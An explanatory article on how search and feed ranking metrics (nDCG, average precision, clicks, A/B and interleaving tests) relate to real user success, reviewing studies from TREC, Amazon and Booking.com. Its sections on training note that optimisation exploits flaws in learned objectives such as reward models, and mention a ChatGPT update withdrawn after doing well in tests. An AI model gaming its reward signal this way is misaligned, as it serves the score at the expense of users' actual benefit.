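# When ranking systems improve on their metrics but users do not find them better: the evidence from search and feeds, and its meaning for AI assistants

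## What does it mean for a ranking system to get better?

A ranking system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. Search engines rank web pages, online shops rank products, and social networks rank posts. Developers change these systems all the time and need to tell whether each change is an improvement. They cannot ask every user about every list, so they rely on measures such as grades from human assessors, clicks, time spent and revenue. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared such measures with how well users fare, and the results are mixed. Whether the measures match how well users fare is now also a question for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which developers train and select using people's ratings and votes.

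When someone types "mahjong" into a search engine, the engine collects pages that might fit, scores them and sorts them. Even with a query, the right order is open to dispute, because the query doesn't show which page a given person wants. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) use this example to ask whether an authoritative page such as Wikipedia's should come first, or a site where people can play the game.

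A social feed has no query at all. The social network X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. The system gathers posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from elsewhere that match the user's history, and drops duplicates, blocked authors and posts the user has already seen. A neural network then predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, among them liking it, replying, sharing it, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

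score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

X gives likes and shares positive weights and blocks and reports negative ones, then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. By choosing the weights, X decides what counts as a good post. In 2023 a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, according to a file discussed in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By late 2026 a like added 0.708 points and a "not interested" subtracted 55.72, according to one user's reading of the public code in Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. If those figures are right, a 1% chance that the user will mark a post "not interested" cancels a 79% chance of a like.

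### Four ways to judge a ranker

To find out whether a new version of a ranker is better than the old one, engineers can compute an offline metric, which is a score based on stored data and labels, without live users. The labels are usually relevance judgments, for which an assessor reads a document and grades how well it answers the query. Engineers can also show the new version to live users and compute an online metric, such as clicks per query or sessions per user, from their behaviour. Many online metrics use engagement signals, which are behaviours that the company reads as signs of interest, such as clicking, replying, sharing or spending time.

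Evaluators can also ask users for a considered judgment, which is what a user says about quality on reflection and may differ from what the same user clicks. Lastly, evaluators can check task success, which is whether users achieved what they came for, measured independently of their opinion.

The four can disagree about a single search. Someone looks for the time of the last train, and the top result is last year's timetable from the right railway. An assessor who doesn't notice the date gives it full marks. The user clicks once and does not come back, which looks like success in the logs. If surveyed then, the user would say the search went well. The user later misses the train because the timetable is out of date.

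Task success is closest to what people want from a search engine, but it is also the hardest to observe at scale. Companies therefore rely mostly on proxy metrics, which are measurable substitutes for the outcome that matters. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports that in 2023 the company ran 719,326 tests in which outside raters graded results, 124,942 side-by-side experiments in which raters said whether they preferred results with or without a proposed change, and 16,871 experiments on live traffic. Google launched 4,781 changes that year. The raters do reflect on quality, but for queries that are not their own, so their answers are closer to relevance judgments than to the considered judgment of the person searching. In the live experiments, Google looks at what people click, how many queries they make, whether they abandon them and how long they take to click, all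 of which are indirect evidence of task success.

### Test collections

Most offline metrics in the research literature come from a test collection, which is a fixed set of documents, queries, and judgments about which documents are relevant to which queries. The librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, developed the method in the 1960s to find out which indexing languages worked best. According to *Standard test collections*, their collection held 1,398 abstracts of aerodynamics articles and 225 queries, with a judgment for every pair, or about 315,000 in all.

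By 1990 researchers had grown dissatisfied with the approach. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, recounts that groups did not use the same data or measures, and that operators of commercial systems doubted that results from such small collections would carry over to their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology responded with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992. A standard TREC collection has 800,000 to a million documents and 50 queries. That makes at least 40 million query-document pairs, far too many for anyone to read, so TREC uses pooling. Each participating system submits its ranked list, the organisers merge the top 100 or so documents from every list, and assessors judge only that pool. Everything outside the pool counts as not relevant. This is fair to the systems that took part, but a later system gets no credit for good documents that they all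 missed.

The great advantage of a test collection is that researchers can reuse it. They can score a new idea the same afternoon, on the same questions as everyone before them, and measure progress over time. The developers of SMART, a retrieval system from Cornell University, kept a copy of each version they entered in the first eight TRECs and later ran every version on every collection. The last versions scored about twice as high as the first.

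That is a doubling of an offline metric, which does not directly measure the benefit to users. The method deliberately leaves out particular users and their tasks, and Voorhees describes doing well on the abstract task as "necessary (though not sufficient)" for supporting real searches. Test collections have nonetheless remained the dominant way to evaluate retrieval systems, as she later wrote in *The Evolution of Cranfield*.

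### Average precision and nDCG

Average precision was one of the most common offline metrics of the 1990s, and many of the early user studies rely on it. For each relevant document in the list, it takes the share of documents from the top through that document that are relevant. It then averages these shares over all the relevant documents known for the query, counting zero for any that the list lacks. Moffat, Thomas and Scholer, in *Users Versus Models*, give the example of a query with three relevant documents, which a system places at ranks 2, 5 and 6. The shares are 1/2, 2/5 and 3/6, and their average is 0.467. The mean of such scores over many queries is mean average precision, or MAP.

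Average precision treats a document as either relevant or not, and at TREC the bar was low: one pertinent sentence was enough. A ranker that put excellent documents first could score the same as one that put barely relevant ones first. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, designed a family of metrics to tell the two apart. They reasoned that highly relevant documents are worth more than marginal ones, and that any document is worth less further down the list, because the user is less likely to reach it. So each document contributes a gain according to its grade, and a divisor that grows with rank shrinks the gain. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain, DCG. In the version that Sakai, in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, calls probably the most widely used, with g(r) for the gain at rank r and l for the last rank that counts:

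DCG = g(1)/log₂(2) + g(2)/log₂(3) + … + g(l)/log₂(l + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the actual list / DCG of the ideal order

The normalised version, nDCG, is therefore 1 for a perfect ordering. For example, a query might have only three documents, which assessors have graded 3, 2 and 0. The gain here equals the grade (a linear gain). One ranker returns the documents best first, and another returns them worst first.

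| Rank | Divisor, log₂(rank + 1) | Contribution, order 3, 2, 0 | Contribution, order 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| DCG | | 4.26 | 2.76 |
| nDCG | | 1 | 0.65 |

Both lists contain the same documents, and the reversed one loses about a third of the score for its order alone. The size of the loss depends on convention. Some evaluations use an exponential gain, 2^grade − 1, which turns grades 3 and 2 into gains of 7 and 3 and gives the reversed list a score of 0.61. With the original discount of Järvelin and Kekäläinen, which divides gains by log₂(rank) but leaves rank 1 undiscounted, the two DCGs are 5 and 3.89 and the reversed list scores 0.78. The choice of convention changes the score but not users' experience of the lists. A given gain in nDCG therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed benefit to users, and researchers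 can only find out how much users benefit by studying them.

The labels can also vary. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) computed nDCG for Amazon's product search using purchases instead of assessors' grades.

Each metric also rests on an assumption about how people read a list. Average precision fits a user who picks one of the relevant documents at random and reads everything down to it. Moffat and colleagues point out that this is plausible only if users base their decisions on documents they have not yet seen. When they tracked the gaze and clicks of 34 people, reading behaviour varied with how many relevant documents people had come across, how far into the search they were and how hard the task was. Whether the assumption matches how people read affects the metric's validity, the degree to which it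 measures what people take it to measure. Validity can be low even when scores are perfectly reproducible.

### The A/B test

Online metrics measure what live users do, and the standard way to compare two systems fairly is an A/B test. The company randomly assigns each user to a control group, which keeps the old system, or a treatment group, which gets the new one. Users stay in the same group on every visit. The company logs what both groups do, computes the same metric for each user, and compares the two groups' averages.

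Random assignment makes the comparison trustworthy. Without it, a comparison can mislead, as in an example from Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), *Introduction and Motivation*: subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more of these problems and also have more reason to stay. Random assignment puts similar numbers of heavy users in both groups, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one comparison in 20 will look significant even if both groups have the same system.

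Before an A/B test, the company has to choose the metric that will decide the outcome. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, the metric must be measurable within a week or two, and the company must have reason to believe that raising it serves its long-term goals. Profit is a poor choice because raising prices increases it now but may drive customers away later. The metric is therefore nearly always a proxy for those long-term goals. Randomisation shows that the new ranker caused the metric to change, but not that users are better off when it rises. A test could also compare survey answers or task success, but clicks and purchases are easier to use because they are already in the logs.

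Live tests are also slow, need a lot of traffic, and risk giving real people poor results, so companies use offline metrics to decide which candidates to test, as Wang and colleagues explain. If the offline metric is wrong, good candidates may never reach a user. Most candidates that do get tested fail. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu put the rate at 10–20% for some measures at Bing and Google.

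### From measuring to training

Developers use these metrics to build ranking systems as well as to compare finished ones. Sakai notes that they tune commercial search engines on nDCG, adjusting the ranker until its lists score higher. They can also tune a ranker on click and purchase logs, without assessors.

A learned objective is a goal that developers fit to data on human behaviour or ratings and then train a system to maximise. X's feed uses something similar. A network learns from past behaviour to predict likes and replies, and the feed puts the posts with the highest predicted scores at the top. For AI assistants, the learned objective is usually a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers collect answers to many prompts, have people rate them or pick the better of two, and fit the reward model to those judgements. The assistant then writes new answers,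 the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write answers that score well. No one has to read the new answers during this stage.

This makes a metric's validity more important. A ranker that engineers only check against a flawed metric will occasionally benefit from the flaws by chance, whereas training searches for anything that raises the score, including ways to exploit the flaws. Harry Shum, then head of research and development at Bing, made a similar point when he introduced Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*. He said that no measure of user satisfaction is perfect, and that once the learning system is powerful enough, the choice of substitute measure strongly influences what kind of results people get.

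### Three findings that are often run together

"The metric went up and users did not benefit" can describe three quite different results.

In some studies the metric improves but researchers detect no benefit to users. *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008) summarises an experiment in which Hersh and colleagues had 24 people search with two systems whose MAP was 0.27 and 0.32. The difference between the systems was statistically significant, but the number of relevant documents people saved did not differ significantly. This does not prove that the benefit is zero, because an experiment with 24 people and six tasks could easily have missed a modest benefit that a larger one might detect.

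In other cases users do benefit, but by less than the metric might suggest. Al-Maskari and colleagues had 56 students search with a better and a worse system for each topic, seven minutes at a time. Average precision was four times as high on the better system, 0.20 against 0.05. Students saved about 50% more relevant documents with it, 3.37 against 2.21, and their satisfaction rose from 2.04 to 2.34 on a four-point scale. These are real gains, and nothing in the definition of average precision implies that a fourfold score means fourfold usefulness. The gains may be smaller than the difference in scores partly because people adapt. Students typed more queries on the worse system, 4.09 per topic against 3.27, whereas an offline score takes the query as given.

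The third result is that the metric improves and users end up worse off. Kohavi and colleagues reported that a bug at Bing that served very poor results raised queries per user by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well in its tests. A larger study of the same metric would only confirm the rise with more confidence. Pursuing a metric that brings no benefit wastes a team's effort, but when a metric rises because users are worse off, the team does more damage the better it gets at raising the metric.

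## Do better offline scores make searchers more successful or more satisfied?

A large gain in an offline score often helps searchers if the metric suits the task. Researchers have seldom detected a benefit from gains of 20% or 30%, but most of their experiments were too small to detect a modest one. The dispute began in 2000. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues point out in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (2010) that before then, researchers rarely if ever checked whether the systems that scored higher on a test collection were also better for users.

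### The experiment that started the dispute

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, first looked for the ranking formula with the best offline score. They tested formulas on *Financial Times* articles from 1991 to 1994, using 14 topics (TREC's word for search questions) from earlier rounds of a TREC track in which people do the searching. The baseline formula, TF*IDF, ranks documents higher when they use the query's words often, and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Its average precision was 0.213. The best alternative, a variant of the Okapi formula, reached 0.385, or 81% higher.

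They then gave both formulas to 12 librarians and 12 graduate students, using identical interfaces. Each person searched on six new topics, three with each formula, for up to 20 minutes per topic. One topic asked which countries import Cuban sugar, and searchers had to save at least one document for every country they found. The researchers measured success by instance recall, the share of all known answers that the saved documents covered. It averaged 0.33 with the baseline and 0.39 with Okapi. The p-value was 0.226, meaning that if the formulas were equally useful, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 23% of the time. Hersh and colleagues therefore did not count the difference as real.

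Finally, they computed offline scores for the six new topics. Okapi still scored higher than the baseline, but by 17.6% instead of 81%. They suggest that the new topics were easier for the baseline because they had about three times as many relevant documents. Selection may have contributed too, since a formula that comes first on 14 topics has probably benefited from some luck and will tend to do less well on others.

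The searchers' instance recall rose by 18.2%, almost the same percentage as average precision on the same topics. Hersh and colleagues noticed the similarity but concluded that the two kinds of evaluation "do not give the same results". Their data do not establish this, because the experiment could not distinguish an 18% gain from no gain.

### Statistical power

A p-value of 0.226 means that the observed gain of 0.06 was about 1.21 times its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.04 to +0.16, or from a small loss to a gain of nearly half. If the true gain was exactly 0.06, an experiment this precise would produce a significant result less than a quarter of the time. This chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is called power, and raising it to the customary 80% would take about five times as much data.

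A test collection needs far less data because it leaves out users. *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2015) notes that this design removes variation between users so that statistical comparisons take fewer resources. Real searchers type different queries, read at different speeds and stop at different points. In the experiment by Hersh and colleagues, the number of documents people opened significantly predicted how many answers they found, but the ranking formula did not.

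Topics vary as well, and six is a small sample, so recruiting more people for the same six would not have shown whether the result holds for other topics. The whole difference in how well people did with the two formulas came from the Cuban sugar topic, where Okapi's average precision was 39% higher. On a topic about declining birth rates, its average precision was more than four times the baseline's (0.229 against 0.055), yet people did no better with it. On two other topics Okapi scored lower than the baseline, and people did no worse. This pattern is evidence against a general benefit of 18%, but it is weak evidence, because only about a dozen people searched each topic with each formula and the Cuban sugar topic had only 16 relevant documents, against an average of 92. Hersh and colleagues suspected that having so few relevant documents amplified random differences between searchers.

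### Three follow-up studies

In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, Turpin and Hersh (2001) gave 24 participants a different task: looking up answers to a handful of factual questions, using systems with a mean average precision of 0.27 and 0.35. The number of questions answered did not differ significantly between the systems, according to a summary by Al-Maskari and colleagues. The experiment had much the same weakness as its predecessor because it used so few people and questions.

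A study can gain statistical power by comparing systems that differ more. In *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) took the output of a strong retrieval system and corrected its mistakes at random until the list reached a chosen score on bpref, the average share of irrelevant material that ranks below a piece of relevant material. Their lists scored from 50% to 98%. They hired 33 people and later excluded six who had not fully understood the task. The participants searched news articles on up to 45 topics and highlighted every distinct answer they could find, such as each US state or territory that holds caucuses instead of primaries.

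Searchers did better with better lists. Average time per topic fell from about 58 minutes at the lowest quality to about 40 at the highest, and the share of answers found rose from 0.38 to 0.56. But the rate at which people found answers rose steeply only between 50% and 60% quality and again above 90%, and stayed roughly flat in between. The unaided system averaged 62%, so on a typical topic its developers could have raised its score to about 90% before searchers got much faster. The exact shape of this relationship is uncertain, because Allan and colleagues had only 32 searches at the lowest level, against 143 at 80%, and different topics at different levels.

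Even with nearly perfect lists of results, people on average found less than 60% of the answers and believed they had finished, a problem that no reordering of the results would fix.

*User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks* (Turpin and Scholer, 2006) tested tasks closer to everyday web search. According to Al-Maskari and colleagues, 30 people worked through 50 topics using artificial result lists whose mean average precision ranged from 0.55 to 0.95. Better lists did not significantly shorten the time needed to find one relevant document. When people had five minutes to find as many relevant documents as they could, they found only slightly more with better lists. Low statistical power is less likely to explain this result, because the study used many topics and the best lists scored over 70% higher than the worst.

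### User adaptation

People may also do well with a poor system because they work around it. *User Adaptation* (Smith and Kantor, 2008) tested this by secretly degrading Google's results. The study asked 36 people to find good information sources on 12 topics and offered $40 to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. Everyone got normal results for the first four topics. For the next four, a control group still got normal results, while a second group always saw results starting at rank 300 of Google's list. A third group usually saw similarly low-ranked results but occasionally got better ones.

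The groups did not differ significantly in how many good sources they found or how long they took. People whose results always came from rank 300 increased their query rate by 0.27 queries a minute relative to the control group, when the average across the experiment was a little under one a minute. The group with erratic results did not speed up. Both groups with degraded results picked out a larger share of the good sources that appeared on their screens, so they may have read the lists more carefully. Smith and Kantor acknowledge that people in the control group may instead have had plenty of good sources and taken only a few.

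Smith and Kantor concluded that people with the degraded systems were as successful as the others. But in their data, people given results from rank 300 found 0.60 fewer good sources per search relative to the control group, with a standard error of 0.41. The average search in the experiment found 1.72, so the best estimate is a loss of about a third, although it could be due to chance. These people also lowered their standards. The share of bad sources among those they marked as good rose by a significant 22 percentage points relative to the control group.

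Turpin and Hersh's participants also adapted. Smith and Kantor report that in the question-answering task, people using the weaker system entered three times as many queries to get the same proportion of answers right. A user study that measures success but not effort can therefore understate the value of a better ranking. Adaptation also has limits, because people can only reword a query after noticing that the results are poor.

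### Larger gaps between systems

Al-Maskari and colleagues designed their 2008 experiment, in which 56 people searched on 56 topics, to avoid the weaknesses of earlier experiments. For each topic, they compared the best-scoring of three search engines with the worst-scoring, which gave a fourfold difference in average precision. The engines differed less overall, averaging 0.09, 0.12 and 0.16 across the searches in the experiment. With the better engine for a topic, people saved about 50% more relevant documents and found the first one in 1.47 minutes instead of 1.83.

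Sirotkin (2011), in *Predicting user preferences*, objected that a fourfold increase is extraordinary, and that the gains in success and especially in satisfaction were small by comparison. To see what happens when the gap narrows, Al-Maskari and colleagues had divided the topics into four groups of 14 by the relative difference between the two systems. In the group with the smallest difference, average precision was 0.14 for the better system and 0.11 for the worse one, a gap of about 30%. People saved 2.50 relevant documents with the better system and 2.32 with the worse one, a difference that was not significant. Turpin and Hersh's systems had also differed by about 30%.

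Users may still benefit from differences smaller than 30%. With 14 topics, the study could easily have missed an 8% increase in saved documents. When Al-Maskari and colleagues combined the two groups with the smaller differences, they had 28 topics and average precision of 0.15 against 0.08. People saved 3.02 documents against 2.46, a significant difference. The benefit appears to shrink with the gap until it is too small to detect amid the variation between people.

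Al-Maskari and colleagues' counting method also made offline scores and success more likely to agree. They counted a saved document only if TREC's assessors had judged it relevant, and the same judgments determined each system's average precision. When they counted every document people saved, the better system's lead fell from about 52% to 34% (5.31 documents against 3.96), but it was still significant across all 56 topics.

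### Preferences between two lists

Sanderson and colleagues suspected that searchers were hard to measure because they adapted, so they had people compare results instead of searching. They showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, two lists of ten results side by side, explained what the searcher wanted, and asked which list was better. The lists came from 19 sets of results that research groups had submitted to TREC for 30 topics. As a check, one in every five comparisons included a list from a completely different topic. Sanderson and colleagues rejected 46 workers who chose such a list, which left 296.

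The researchers deliberately paired systems that had returned the same number of relevant documents, so the differences were much subtler than in most earlier experiments. The workers preferred the list with the higher nDCG in 65% of 247 comparisons and the other list in 27%, and the rest were ties.

That overall figure includes many easy cases, because in about half of the comparisons one list had no relevant results. In those comparisons, workers agreed with nDCG 72% of the time and disagreed 20%. Where both lists contained something relevant, as in most comparisons between two competent search engines, agreement fell to 58%, and workers preferred the list with the lower nDCG 34% of the time. A simple count of relevant results in the top ten did little better than chance in these cases, with 49% agreement and 42% disagreement.

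The workers' comments help explain the misses. In the 1,307 comments that gave a preference, the most common reasons were about whether results were on topic, but 265 comments mentioned a specific link, such as a Wikipedia article or the ESPN home page. Others cited clearer presentation, more trustworthy sites or fewer advertisements. Assessors had labelled each document only as relevant or not, so nDCG could not account for these other reasons.

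Sirotkin ran a similar comparison with 31 students and a major web search engine. One list showed results in the engine's order, and the other showed the engine's top 50 results in random order. The students preferred the shuffled list in about 26% of cases. Shuffling shouldn't improve a ranking, so this suggests that much of the disagreement between people and metrics comes from the people, or from results so similar that their order hardly matters. nDCG still predicted the students' preferences better than average precision or plain precision did, and did so better when computed over the top seven or eight results than over the top ten, perhaps because people pay little attention to the last few.

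Side-by-side comparison is sensitive because the same person sees both lists at once and cannot compensate for the weaker one by typing another query. This also limits what it can establish. Searchers normally see one list, and Sanderson and colleagues caution that a preference says nothing about whether people would be more satisfied or complete their tasks more effectively. Someone may rightly prefer the list with the better fourth result and still find the answer in the first result of either. (Interleaving, which mixes two rankings and counts clicks, likewise picks up small differences by offering a choice.)

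### Why the results differ

| Study | Offline quality compared | People, topics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh and colleagues | Average precision 0.275 and 0.324 | 24, 6 | Instance recall 0.33 and 0.39, not significant |
| Turpin and Hersh | Average precision 0.27 and 0.35 | 24, a handful | No significant difference in questions answered |
| Allan and colleagues | bpref from 50% to 98% | 33, 45 | Share of answers found up from 0.38 to 0.56, with a flat stretch in the rate of finding them |
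| Turpin and Scholer | Average precision from 0.55 to 0.95 | 30, 50 | No significant change in time to one document, small gain in number found |
| Smith and Kantor | Google's top results and results from rank 300 | 36, 12 | No significant difference in good sources found |
| Al-Maskari and colleagues | Average precision 0.05 and 0.20 | 56, 56 | Relevant documents saved up from 2.21 to 3.37 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Pairs chosen to be similar | 296, 30 | Higher nDCG preferred in 65% of comparisons |

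Small gaps and few topics are enough to explain the first two results, and adaptation probably accounts for part of Smith and Kantor's. Neither explanation works well for Turpin and Scholer's task of finding a single document, where the lists differed greatly and there were 50 topics. The likely reason is that average precision was the wrong metric for that task. If a query has three relevant documents, a list with them at ranks 1, 6 and 10 has an average precision of 0.54, and a list with them at ranks 1, 2 and 3 has an average precision of 1. Someone who needs only one document finds it at the top of either list.

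*The Psychophysics of Search* (Scholer, 2012) describes a later experiment that used a more suitable measure. Students had to find one useful document quickly, as if for an impatient boss. The experimenters varied the relevance of the top result and kept the pattern of relevance in the other nine constant. The median search took 89.6 seconds with an irrelevant document at the top and 70.5 seconds with a highly relevant one, a highly significant difference. A document that was relevant but not highly so was not significantly better than an irrelevant one. A system can therefore raise its average precision by finding additional, marginally relevant documents without saving people much time.

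Searchers also disagree with assessors about what is relevant. Scholer grouped the participants by how readily they accepted documents as relevant. When the top result was relevant, people who tended to accept documents that TREC's assessors had rejected saved only about three seconds, which was not statistically significant, while stricter people saved about 16 seconds. An average over all searchers can therefore hide a real benefit for the stricter ones.

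The choice of metric can change which system scores higher. *A comparison of evaluation measures given how users perform on search tasks* divides metrics into those that measure precision near the top of the list and those that summarise more of the list, including how many relevant documents it misses. Systems submitted to one TREC track in 2006 could compare quite differently under the two kinds. A claim that one system is better than another is incomplete unless it specifies the task, because a lawyer who needs every precedent and a traveller who needs one timetable may do better with different systems.

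### Satisfaction and modern result pages

In the experiment by Al-Maskari and colleagues, offline scores predicted satisfaction less well than success. Average precision correlated at 0.42 with the number of relevant documents people saved, but at only 0.12 with their satisfaction, which was not significant. On the 14 topics with the widest absolute gap in average precision, the better system averaged 0.47 and the worse one 0.05, yet satisfaction was 2.35 and 2.21 on the four-point scale, not a significant difference. A cruder measure, the share of relevant documents among the first 200 results, correlated better with satisfaction, at 0.36. Al-Maskari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Huffman and Hochster, in which seven people assessed results for 200 queries from Google's logs. The more relevant the first three results were, the more satisfied people were with the search. Most people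 look at closer to three results than 200, but Al-Maskari's participants had been told to save as many documents as possible, which gave them a reason to look further.

These experiments used plain lists of documents. Search engines now add maps, images, advertisements and direct answers, so the choice of metric matters more. In *Meta-evaluation of online and offline web search evaluation metrics*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found that both offline metrics and online ones, such as clicks, correlated significantly with users' satisfaction. Offline metrics correlated better with satisfaction on pages with the traditional ten links, while online metrics did better when the engine mixed in other kinds of results.

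Someone who searches for the population of Melbourne can read the figure at the top of the page and leave. A metric that scores only the linked documents leaves out the value of that direct answer. Thomas, Moffat and colleagues (2018), in *Better Effectiveness Metrics for SERPs, Cards, and Rankings*, studied how much such omissions matter at Bing. They collected relevance judgments for 994 common queries and compared several offline metrics with the behaviour logged in almost 10 million searches. They did not ask anyone about satisfaction. As a proxy, they counted a search as successful unless the user later entered a similar query in the same session, or gave up and typed something like "google".

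With their usual settings, the metrics predicted this success rate poorly, with a best correlation of about 0.11. A scaled version of DCG over the top ten results had a correlation of −0.22 on the queries set aside for testing, but Thomas and colleagues attributed the negative sign to that sample and found a slight positive correlation or none in others. When they tuned the metrics to fit users' behaviour, several correlations rose to about 0.18, and the best settings for DCG and precision ignored everything below the first result. Judging every element on the page and crediting answers that people could read without clicking raised the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.24.

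A correlation of 0.24 means that a query's score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how queries rank by success. The proxy for success may partly explain why the correlation is so weak, because some people reword a query after a successful search and others give up without typing anything more. The queries were also popular ones that Bing already handled well, so there was little failure for any metric to predict. More importantly, Thomas and colleagues compared different queries on one engine. Some queries are harder to satisfy than others whatever the ranking, so the correlations do not show how much users would gain if Bing raised the score on the same queries. To find that out, a company has to change the ranker and compare how users fare with the old and new versions.

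## Do offline gains hold up when real customers use the system?

Offline gains can carry over reliably when the offline labels and the online metric record the same behaviour. At Amazon, where both counted purchases, the best offline metrics correctly predicted the winner of a live test in 97% of clear-cut cases. But at Booking.com, the size of a model's offline gain had no detectable relationship to its effect on the business. Most academic researchers have no live customers to test on, and more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on offline evaluation, according to a count cited in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026).

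### Purchases at Amazon

Wang and colleagues collected 114 live comparisons between pairs of rankers for Amazon's product search. Each was an interleaving experiment, which mixed the two rankers' results into one list and compared how many units customers bought from each ranker's results. The difference was statistically significant for 101 pairs.

The researchers then ran about two million recent customer queries through the rankers and scored the resulting lists with 36 offline metrics. For each metric, they calculated directional agreement, the share of pairs in which the ranker that scored higher on the metric also did better in the live test. nDCG over the top ten results, with past purchases as labels, agreed with the live test on 107 of the 114 pairs (94%), including 98 of the 101 pairs with a significant live difference (97%). It agreed on nine of the other 13 pairs, which is about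 what guessing might produce.

The 95% confidence intervals are 88% to 97% for all pairs and 92% to 99% for the significant ones. These intervals are calculated as if the pairs were independent. But the 114 pairs include only 113 different rankers, many of which appear in more than one pair, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The choice of formula made little difference. A metric that counted purchased products in the top ten, ignoring their order, still agreed on 92% or 93% of all pairs. The labels mattered far more. Wang and colleagues also tried labelling each product with an estimated purchase probability, which is the number of purchases divided by the number of times customers saw the product, corrected for its position on the page. Metrics built on these labels agreed on only 62% to 75% of all pairs, and on 66% to 78% of the significant ones.

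The weaker metrics still separated rankers clearly offline. With purchase-probability labels, the difference in nDCG was statistically significant for more than 99% of all possible pairs of rankers, a slightly higher share than with plain purchases. With two million queries, a team can be almost certain which ranker has the higher offline score and still pick the one that does worse with real customers a quarter of the time.

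### Business results at Booking.com

Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez of the travel site Booking.com published a less encouraging result in 2019. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports that they examined 23 comparisons between an existing model and a new one. According to Motohashi's slides on the paper, *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), a randomised trial had already shown that the existing model was valuable.

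Some of the models were classifiers, which might predict whether someone is planning a family trip. Bernardi and colleagues scored these by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. They scored rankers by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a list 1 point if the first correct item is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. They then compared changes in these scores with changes in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book.

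The correlation between offline and business gains was −0.1. For 23 comparisons, the standard formula gives a 90% confidence interval from about −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. Pooling such different models may also have hidden a relationship, because a 1% gain in a family-trip classifier's ROC AUC is not comparable to a 1% gain in a hotel ranker's reciprocal rank.

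Bernardi and colleagues suggested several reasons why a better model might not help the business. One is that earlier versions may have already captured nearly all the available value. Another is that a new model often makes the same decisions as the old one. In Motohashi's example, the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of its errors but makes new errors in 5% of all cases. The two models then differ in only about 15% of cases, so few customers see any change. A third of those changes are for the worse.

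A model can also become too good at predicting a proxy, such as clicks. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked, presumably to compare the hotels, but having so many similar options made them less likely to book. Lastly, customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling. These explanations are all plausible, but the correlation can't show which of them applied to which model.

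Offline metrics also leave out speed and presentation. Booking.com found that making its site about 30% slower to respond reduced conversion, the share of visitors who book, by about 0.5%, according to *150 successful machine learning models*, acolyer's blog post about the company's paper. A more accurate model that takes longer to run could therefore lose bookings. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) describes a news site where a more sophisticated algorithm raised the click rate by 35%, while changing the size and position of the recommendation box raised it by 100%.

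Even so, Acolyer notes that Booking.com's machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects. Some of the largest improvements came from changing what a model predicted, for example by learning customers' preferences from their reviews instead of their clicks.

### Why the two results differ

| | Amazon | Booking.com |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 114 pairs of rankers for product search | 23 pairs of models with many different purposes |
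| Offline labels | Purchases | Whatever each model predicts, such as clicks |
| Live outcome | Units bought | A business metric, such as conversion |
| Live test | Interleaving | Randomised trial with separate groups |
| Question | Does the offline metric name the live winner? | Do larger offline gains bring larger business gains? |
| Result | Yes for 94% of pairs, with the best metrics | Correlation of −0.1 |

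The two companies measured different things. Suppose five new models improve offline by 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and all five increase bookings, but the model with the largest offline gain increases them the least. The offline and online results agree in direction every time, yet the sizes of the gains may be negatively correlated. Booking.com's result therefore shows that developers could not use the size of an offline gain to predict the size of the benefit. It doesn't show that choosing models by their offline metrics often led to the wrong choice.

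Amazon's test was also easier to pass, because both the offline and live scores were based on purchases. A ranker scored well offline if it placed customers' recent purchases near the top, and it scored well in the live test if customers then bought products. Booking.com's models often predicted something less closely tied to the business outcome. For example, a model that estimates whether a traveller's dates are flexible can become more accurate without increasing bookings.

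The type of live test probably contributed too. Interleaving is much more sensitive than an A/B test, which is why Amazon found a clear winner for 101 of 114 pairs. Booking.com's estimates of business effects would have contained more random error, which weakens a correlation.

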